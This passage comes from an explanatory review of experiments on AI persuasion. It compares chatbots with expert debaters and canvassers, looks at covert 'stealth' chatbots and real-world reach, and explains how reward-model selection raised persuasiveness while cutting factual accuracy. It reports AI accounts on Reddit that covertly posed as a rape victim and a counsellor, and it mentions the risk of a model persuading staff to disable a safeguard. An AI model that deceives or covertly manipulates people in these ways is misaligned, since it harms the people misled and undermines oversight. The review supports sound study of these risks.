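The conversations had a large effect on behaviour and a much smaller one on ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if ratings were easier to change. Petition signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, where ratings of the petition moved by 0.15 standard deviations. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a cash bonus. They made slightly more clicks in a tedious task that earned it money, although that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

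The researchers then tested whether the approaches that moved ratings most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Because each data point is a group of participants, these correlations only compare approaches. Individuals who changed their ratings may still have been more likely to sign.

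These correlations also don't establish that the true relationship is zero. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.55. With eight data points and a measured correlation of 0.18, the range is about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, from 16.2 to 23.7 extra points, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

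The comparison between prompts is more convincing. In the first experiment, a prompt that told the model to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual prompt was again among the best at changing ratings, yet it raised signing the least of the eight prompts. The increase was still 16.2 points, so information does move people to act, though no better than the alternatives, which included asking people to plan when they would sign and leading them through a series of small commitments. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

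Participants' own reports are consistent with this. In the first experiment, ratings moved further in conditions where participants said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87 across conditions. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15.

Differences in who responded help explain the split. The conversations affected ratings mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and signing mainly among people who did. Someone who rates a petition 6 out of 7 both before and after the conversation has a stance shift of zero, but the conversation may still have led them to sign. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. A stance-shift score does not measure mobilisation. An election campaign that mainly uses AI to get its own supporters to vote could therefore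 choose the wrong model if it relied on a ranking by stance shift.

Demand effects can also influence petition signing. The model's messages included a request to sign, and participants could do so immediately afterwards in a paid study, so some may have signed to be agreeable. This is less likely than with a rating because signing required a real name and email address, but giving those is still a small commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to more consequential behaviour such as vaccination.

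Results from other experiments vary with the action measured. In the contest with professional canvassers, AI also raised more in real donations to a charity than the canvassers did. When the same people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect from either AI or the canvassers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a decision with more at stake. Some of its 572 participants could win £97 in a lottery and had to decide how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. The larger sum may explain the difference, but it may equally be that advice on a decision is gentler than a pitch for donations.

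Whether behaviour changes along with ratings can also depend on the direction of the argument. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, people who had heard a case against a conspiracy theory wrote markedly more accurate ones. People who had heard a case for the theory believed it more, but their posts changed little. Perhaps they were too unsure of the new belief to want to be associated with it. Because the posts were an exercise, they show what people were willing to write but are weak evidence of what they would publish.

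### People who did not agree to listen

All these experiments use paid participants who have agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this enforced exposure and note that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. "Enforced" is a little strong for some designs. In the 2025 levers experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect a fixed fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Many people seem to find a political conversation with an AI interesting enough to continue once it has begun, and the harder problem for a persuader outside the laboratory is starting one.

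Kalla designed the eight-week field experiment to address that problem. It included people whose chatbot argued covertly, a group with an unmodified chatbot, and a group that used an unmodified chatbot and then had the one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth argument had less than a tenth of the effect of that single conversation. On a question with two possible answers, the effects correspond to shifts of 1 percentage point for the stealth chatbot and 21 for the open conversation. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a shift as small as the stealth chatbot's, but its true effect is unlikely to have been more than a third of the open conversation's.

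The laboratory result therefore replicated in people who had spent weeks using a chatbot for their own purposes. But no effect appeared when the argument was left to arise by itself. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations.

Several differences between the two conditions could have contributed to the gap. People who rarely discussed economic policy with the stealth chatbot would have seen few arguments, and because it had to hide its purpose, it could not fill the screen with evidence for one side. The open conversation came at the end of the study, so its effect had probably had less time to fade. It also made the desired answer obvious, which the stealth chatbot did not. This design cannot separate these causes, which is a serious limitation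 for judging how much of the laboratory effect is real. The causes matter less for estimating what a company could achieve by quietly tilting its chatbot on one issue, because that depends on the stealth chatbot's total effect, which was close to zero.

### The missing effects in the world

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, we might expect to see the effects by now. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for them after the American midterm elections and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side. The Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Effective late persuasion would have led the polls to underestimate the Republicans instead. Covert foreign campaigns had done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations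 that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

The election evidence is weaker than it looks. An advertisement is a one-way message, whether a person or an AI wrote it, while the large effects come from conversation. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons. The Republicans might also have lost by more without their advertisements, and there is no comparison group to test this.

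Campaign chatbots are a closer match to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of candidates using them to text voters before the midterms. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change voters' minds. According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied.

A rough calculation shows how much that number matters:

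average influence = share of people reached × shift among those reached × share of the shift that lasts

If every voter who replied moved by 12.9 points, as in the expert-human contest, the average shift across all the voters the campaign texted would be 0.22 points, with 1.7 percent replying. If 14 percent of that shift lasted ten months, 0.03 points would remain. A persuader that beats every human expert could therefore have the effect measured in the contest without detectably changing an election result.

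Simon likewise argues that it has become very cheap to persuade someone who is listening, but not to get anyone to listen. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including what a campaign pays to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but far smaller than the cost of running a chatbot would suggest. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, whoever writes it, and argues that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult.

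One experiment outside the laboratory points the other way. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to dispute. Linch reports that the accounts, which ran on GPT-4o, performed at about the 98th percentile of human users. When OpenAI had paid contractors to rate arguments the same model wrote in the style of that forum, the model scored at about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, and the experiment was widely condemned. The posters had asked for arguments, though, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Its success therefore fits with attention being the scarce resource elsewhere.

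Linch nonetheless trusts a general impression of real-world effects more than the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion. This estimate depends on a broad definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole communities believe. A system could be mediocre at most of these even if it were the best in the world at changing a rating in a 14-minute chat.

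One defense of the experiments is that a capability score measures how far a persuader moves someone who is listening, and isn't meant to forecast influence. Hackenburg and colleagues write of their own contest that superlative persuasive ability "does not imply limitless reach". They expect identity checks and limits on access to keep AI away from many of its targets, and note that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from people who aren't being paid. They are less confident that people will dismiss arguments they know to be AI-generated, since labelling messages as such has not been found to make them less persuasive.

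The reply works well for safety testing. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model could talk an employee into switching off a safeguard is studying people who have to read what the model writes, so the first term in the calculation is close to one. It is also close to one for people who choose to spend hours a day with an AI companion. Kalla's result gives little reason for reassurance in either case, because the stealth chatbot had to wait for a subject that its users seldom needed to discuss. The reply does not justify election predictions that multiply a laboratory effect by the number of voters. Those predictions also need a figure for reach, and the figures measured so far are low.

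## Comparing AI with human persuaders

Researchers can compare the stance shifts of AI and human persuaders directly when both argue for the same positions under the same scoring rules. How impressive a win is depends on the opponent. A survey worker who learned a minute ago which side to argue is much easier to beat than a champion debater with three weeks' notice and the chance of a cash prize. In Anthropic's 2024 study, for example, the AI nearly tied with human persuaders who were amateurs.

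The choice of issues can also favour one side. A model can produce arguments on almost any policy, while people argue best on subjects they know, so a contest on unfamiliar issues may handicap the humans. In text chat, a model can write far more than a person, and far faster. Experimenters can keep this difference to learn which persuader would have more influence in a real chat, or remove it to get closer to learning which makes the better case. They also have to decide what to tell persuadees about their partner, because people who think they are talking to a machine may respond differently.

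### The early contests

In reviewing earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that a debating system described in 2021 could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Bai and colleagues found that short policy messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were about as persuasive as messages written by ordinary people. Readers did not know who had written which. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, they found the human messages persuasive for their good stories and personal experience, and the AI messages for their logic and clear facts.

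Salvi and colleagues tested persuasion in live debates. They paired participants at random with another person or with GPT-4, and gave some debaters their opponent's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation, as Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes. GPT-4 shifted people's views further than human debaters did when it had those details, but there was no clear difference when it didn't. In an example from PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, GPT-4 presented a universal basic income to Republicans as a way to promote growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

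The 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no difference between AI and humans (g = 0.02). If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, this effect equals half a point. The pooled comparisons were very different, and their results varied widely. Five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested single messages instead of conversations. Two came from a study of vaccination messages that measured only how persuasive the messages seemed, and one came from a quiz with right and wrong answers and real money at stake. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

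Tadepalli sees a clear trajectory across these and later studies, with AI going from matching ordinary people to outperforming experts. Better models are probably part of the reason. However, the field moved from single messages to live conversation over the same period, and the levers experiments found the same model more persuasive in conversation. The studies can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the change in format.

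### The contest with expert humans

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy stances, and the fourth measured donations. Software randomly assigned each persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chat in which GPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The two parties took turns writing for two to ten exchanges, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The opinion score was the average of three ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

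Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI served as the AI persuaders. The researchers told them all to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier experiments. The researchers also tried to give the human persuaders every reasonable advantage.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
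| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted for the policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else had to argue the stances that won the vote. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their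 careers.

The four best persuaders in each of the last three groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 times the ratio of their effect to AI's. Debaters averaged about £8.50 per conversation, compared with the £15 they would have earned by matching AI.

AI moved people 12.9 points further than the control chat did, and it outperformed every group of human persuaders. It also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues. The lead was somewhat smaller among persuadees who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

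A few people could still be far more persuasive than the human average. The highest estimate for any single human was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's average in the same experiments. That estimate is conservative because the statistical model pulls each person's noisy result toward their group's average, and a typical debater held only about 18 conversations. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Of 318 individual estimates, three were significantly above AI's, when about 16 would be expected by chance if every human were exactly as persuasive as AI. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of a person who can match AI, though such rare people may exist.

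The result covers typed conversations between strangers. Friends or doctors whom people already trust might do better, and so might salespeople, negotiators and politicians, whom the researchers did not test. The software blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so humans could not use prepared paragraphs as a real campaign worker would. They also could not type while waiting for a reply. Most of the canvassers' 10,000 conversations were probably spoken, which would have put them at a further disadvantage.

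### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Chess players improved by studying the programs that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the elite debaters back, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the persuadee's stance, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

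After coaching, the debaters wrote more like AI, with messages that were 19 percent longer and made more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Measured against AI's score in the same study, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. About half of that change came from their own improvement, and the rest presumably came from a slightly lower AI score the second time.

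The researchers then limited the AI's reply speed and message length. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The constrained AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages about as long as the debaters'. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers adjusted the requested length each day until the AI's running average matched the debaters'.

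The constrained AI no longer led the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without its advantages in speed and length, AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world who had received eight hours of coaching. Uncoached debaters might still have lost to the constrained AI by a point or two, judging by how far each fell short of unconstrained AI in separate studies.

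The match was not quite equal even so. The researchers equalised the length of messages, but conversations with the constrained AI ran for 6.4 turns on average and those with coached debaters for 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per message gives rough totals:

| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Words in total (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 6.4 | 350 |
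| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 280 |

The constrained AI wrote about a quarter more than the debaters and got the same result. For the unconstrained AI, about 1,550 additional words added 4.2 points, so most of its effect came from an amount of text that a human could also have written. Getting people to keep talking may itself be a skill, however.

Another experiment found no sign that shortening an AI's messages made it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues told a model arguing against conspiracy theories to be as brief as it could while remaining persuasive. This cut its output from 1,226 words a conversation to 588, and belief fell by 13.8 points, which is at least as much as with the standard version, as far as the data show. The two results are compatible, because even the brief version wrote far more than the constrained AI and had no imposed delay. Perhaps most of the persuasive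 effect comes from the first few hundred words, so that cutting 1,200 to 600 is harmless but cutting 1,900 to 350 is not. It may also be easier to be brief about a conspiracy theory, where one well-chosen fact can refute a central claim, than about a policy with many costs and benefits.

### Asking for real money

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a task that suited the professionals. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Persuadees talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with the control chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity.

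Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and it also increased the amount that donors gave. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is a safer number than the paper's headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio varies widely across that range.

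Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had done well in earlier research on political action, while the canvassers relied on their experience. Although the canvassers were well paid and arguing for a familiar cause, they lost by more than they had on policy. However, only 50 pence was at stake, and the researchers had given it to persuadees minutes earlier. It is easier to persuade someone to give up such a small windfall than to sign up for a monthly payment, which is worth far more to a charity.

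### Campaign advertisements and rankings of models

Campaigns reach most voters through advertisements, so Chen and colleagues used those as the human benchmark. The first of their two experiments included 12,988 Americans, some of whom watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while chatbots arguing the same side raised it by 20.3 points.

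The second comparison, on opposing a $15 minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human-made video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their own 2025 study. The advertisement moved opinion by 9.7 points in that study, or 5.9 after the researchers reweighted the result to match the new participants. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, about 4 more than the original estimate and about 8 more than the reweighted one.

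The chatbots had much more time to make their case. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the model, while the advertisement lasted a minute. This may not matter to a campaign deciding where to spend its money, because it cannot make its advertisements ten minutes long. But the result doesn't show that AI would be more persuasive than a person given the same ten minutes, so the contest with debaters and canvassers is better evidence about skill.

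The ranking of the models, with Claude first and Grok last overall, depends heavily on the prompt. Half of the conversations used a plain request to persuade, and half used the information-based instructions from the levers experiments. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, the effects in percentage points were:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
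| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with one prompt and last with the other. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but the first experiment found a similar drop for the older GPT-4.1, from 17.1 to 12.7, so the pattern is probably real. Claude is therefore the most persuasive on average across the two prompts, but someone who wanted to misuse GPT-5 would choose the prompt that works better. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a Claude model, Opus 4.6, was consistently the most persuasive, but they gave every model the information prompt in their opinion studies. If that prompt makes the GPT models less persuasive, their results understate how persuasive those models can be, and therefore also understate AI's lead over humans.

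All seven models that Chen and colleagues tested date from 2025. Their successors may rank differently.

### What changes when people think they are talking to an AI

An AI might also shift people's stances further than a human would because of how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some participants believed their partner was another participant, and others believed it was an AI. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's view, so the experiments isolate the effect of that belief.

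People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. They used "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino and Jung think people argue back less because they see little point in trying to change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought its position was hard-coded or it had no real opinion. Arguing back matters because it makes people think of new reasons for what they already believe.

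Tomaino reports that three predictions of this explanation held. The AI label's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, and when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they read a message they could not answer. This last result fits an experiment described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, in which policy texts labelled as AI-written persuaded readers as much as the same texts labelled as written by a human expert or not labelled at all.

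Other evidence fits the theory less well. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that dialogues with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people realised they were talking to an AI, although the conversations gave them plenty of room to argue. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* likewise found little evidence that the AI's identity drove its effect on false beliefs. The topic may explain the difference. People have little invested in morning exercise and can let the point go, whereas someone with a favourite conspiracy theory may defend it against anyone, human or AI.

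Salvi and colleagues' debates seem to support Tomaino and Jung, because people who believed they were debating an AI shifted more. But about three quarters of those facing GPT-4 guessed correctly, and the guesses were not randomly assigned. Some people may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because they had changed their minds and preferred to think a computer had persuaded them.

People's other beliefs about an AI also affect how persuasive it is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. They found that describing ChatGPT as politically biased made it less persuasive. When a label says only "AI", some readers can think of an impartial expert and others of a company's mouthpiece, so the label's effect could change as public opinion of these systems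 does.

This complicates the result of the speed limit. Even without a label, a 300-word answer that arrives instantly shows that the writer is an AI. The slower, briefer AI seemed more human, but it also had less room for facts. If people argued back more because it seemed human, that change in their behaviour explains some of the 4.2 points it lost. The persuadees' ratings suggest that the missing facts mattered more, since the ratings that fell most were for the strength of the AI's arguments and how much people had learned. Telling everyone whether their partner was an AI or a human, in both the slow and the fast conditions, would separate the two explanations.

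### Whether moving people further means arguing better

People commonly call whoever wins more people over the better arguer, and the human scores in the 2026 contest partly support this. Random laypeople scored lowest, tournament winners and canvassers scored higher, and elite debaters scored highest, which is roughly the order we would expect if the measure reflects skill. But the more expert groups were also better paid and better prepared, so skill may not explain all of the differences.

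The tie at human speed is the main reason not to interpret the AI result the same way. If the AI's individual arguments were better than the coached debaters', it should have kept some lead when it could write only 55 words at a time, but it kept none. Its advantage in the open contest seems to come from how much it can present to a person in 14 minutes. For someone worried about mass persuasion, that capability may be the one that matters, but a debating judge would not score it as better reasoning.

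UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader in conversations about decisions such as going vegan or attending university. GPT-4 also gave practical help by recommending particular vegan brands and universities. Learning which cheese to buy could make someone more willing to go vegan, but that is different from being persuaded by an argument about animals or the climate.

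Wording can affect readers even when the opinion stays the same. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write a paragraph giving their view on a political question, then had an AI write a version for them to edit and approve. Readers who did not know which versions involved AI rated those versions 23 points more informative on a 0 to 100 scale, 9.5 points clearer and 8 points more confident. They also thought the writers were better educated. Some of these differences may reflect real improvements, since the AI sometimes had only a numerical rating to work from and had to supply the reasons itself. But smaller differences remained when it only rewrote the person's own paragraph. In a further experiment, AI writing persuaded readers more when it changed their impression of the writer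 more.

Transcript analysis has not settled what makes chatbots persuasive. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. People shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested concrete actions, and less where it challenged or rebutted them. Using named sources and numbers made no detectable difference. The strategies may be a response to the shift as much as a cause of it. A chatbot has more to rebut when the person is resisting, so the smaller shifts don't establish that rebuttal backfires. Similarly, it is more natural to suggest calling a senator to someone who has already been persuaded.

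The human persuaders' choice of strategy also did not explain why AI outperformed them. They told Hackenburg and colleagues that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI still led them by 6.0 points.

*Leading and Misleading* (Hayes and Meader, 2026) concludes that message quality is also a poor guide to persuasion. It compared AI and human authors who had the same instructions to persuade people to do sensible or foolish things. AI did better on every measure, but its lead was smaller on changes in attitude and behaviour. A better test would keep length and speed equal, tell either all participants or none of them who their partner is, and have independent judges rate whether the reasons given are true and relevant. Stance shift would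 then be one result among several, and an AI could do better than humans on it but worse on the others.

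## Why the score can rise while accuracy falls

AI seems to be more persuasive than expert humans because it can tell someone more in a few minutes, so it matters how much of that is true. In their 2025 levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the features of an AI persuader and checked whether its factual claims were true. The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate.

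### What made the models more persuasive

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. 42,357 British adults took part, some of them more than once, which brought the total number of participations to 76,977. The 707 policy stances they discussed with a model covered subjects such as health, tax and immigration, and the researchers balanced left-wing and right-wing positions. The 19 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then among the most advanced.

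The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model and each model a prompt. One prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Others recommended a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Some models also received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. Companies train their models in different and mostly undisclosed ways, so the researchers gave ten open models the same conversational training to isolate the effect of size.

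| Change to the persuader | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model picks the replies (two open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Information prompt | +2.3 against the plain prompt | −10 to −16 against other prompts (newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Higher, among models with the same conversational training |
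| Imitating successful conversations (two open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |

The study's headline figures are the largest gains from post-training and from prompting. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, which matches the result for a small Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The gain was 32 percent across both open models and about 6 percent across commercial models, which had already had extensive post-training. The information prompt's gain of 27 percent is an average over all the experiments, so it is a better guide to what a typical user of the method could expect.

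Personalisation added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5 percent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, but the much larger levers experiments found a substantial one.

Whether post-training matters more than size depends on how much bigger the model gets. On this trend, ten times the computing power would make a frontier model 15 percent more persuasive, and a hundred times would make it 30 percent more persuasive, slightly more than the information prompt did. Over the study's full range of models, which spans a factor of more than 10,000, the same trend adds over 6 points. The ranking is most useful to someone who already has a frontier model and wants to make it more persuasive cheaply.

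### How to train a model for stance shift

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. In one, they trained models to imitate successful conversations. They dropped conversations by the weakest models, then predicted each persuadee's final rating from their first rating, the issue and their personal details. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final rating most exceeded the prediction, and trained Llama models on about 9,300 of them.

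The Llama models became more accurate but no more persuasive. A conversation can produce a larger stance shift than predicted because the persuadee happened to be easy to persuade, and a model that imitates it then learns little about persuasion. The accuracy gain may have come from GPT-4o, which wrote many of the examples.

The method that worked used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be:

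1. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations with before-and-after ratings.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that the reward model could learn to judge unfinished conversations.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the final persuasive outcome from each fragment. It also had to predict other things, such as the persuadee's next message, which made it less likely to learn quirks of the data.
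4. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This process doesn't check whether a reply is true. Suppose one reply contains three true claims, and another contains four true claims and two false ones. If each claim, true or false, moves people 0.3 points toward the assigned position, the first reply moves them 0.9 points and the second moves them 1.8. A reward model that predicts these shifts well will score the second reply higher. If the developer subtracted half a point for every false claim, the second reply would score 0.8, below the first reply's 0.9. The loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on what the developer decides to reward.

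In the experiments, selecting replies this way lowered the open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The 12.5-point fall came with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's methods are not public, so the experiments can't show which part of the update caused it. But larger models with the same conversational training were both more persuasive and more accurate.

### More claims, and more false ones

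To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did.

Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their average ratings correlated with the fact-checking model's at 0.84. This is good agreement, but these messages all came from the older GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show how well the model rated messages from the newer models. A persuader that makes 25 claims may also resort to obscure ones, which a web search could fail to confirm even when they are true.

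The persuasive effect rose with claim count, the number of fact-checkable statements in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasive effect. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. The researchers estimated that claim count explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

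They also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. To do this, they used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on the outcomes of other conversations. The last two rows of this table are approximate because they are products of the averages above them.

| | All conversations | 500 expected to persuade most |
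|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims per conversation | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.8 |

People in the most persuasive conversations heard more than three times as many true claims as average, and more than seven times as many false ones. At 0.3 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 points of the 6.5-point increase.

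Two analyses tested whether the false claims themselves helped persuade people. In one, researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of how persuasive a model that lied freely could be. In Anthropic's 2024 study, by contrast, the prompt that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive.

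The other analysis compared conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasive effect, and replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one was associated with 0.30 points less. By that estimate, an additional false claim was associated with almost no gain. The second experiment's estimate was in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out that false claims worked as well as true ones. Both comparisons are between different models and prompts, which may also differ in the quality of the arguments they produce.

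#### What the 2026 contest adds

The results were less reassuring in the contest with expert humans, where Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, some with AI persuaders and some with humans. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent (R² = 0.75). If only true claims persuaded people, leaving out the false ones should have improved the prediction, but it made it worse.

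With 13 conditions, the difference between 0.89 and 0.75 could be chance. Counting only accurate claims also adds error, because the checker will sometimes misjudge whether a claim is true. But the researchers found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect, which conflicts with the estimate from the third levers experiment.

Persuadees barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with persuadees' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, so asking people how much they learned cannot replace fact-checking. However, a high score did not require low accuracy. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

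The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness either. The AI that had to write at human speed and length made about 12 claims per conversation. After coaching, the elite debaters made 1.6 more claims, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as this AI, so either their claims were more persuasive on average or they persuaded people in other ways.

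### Voters in three countries

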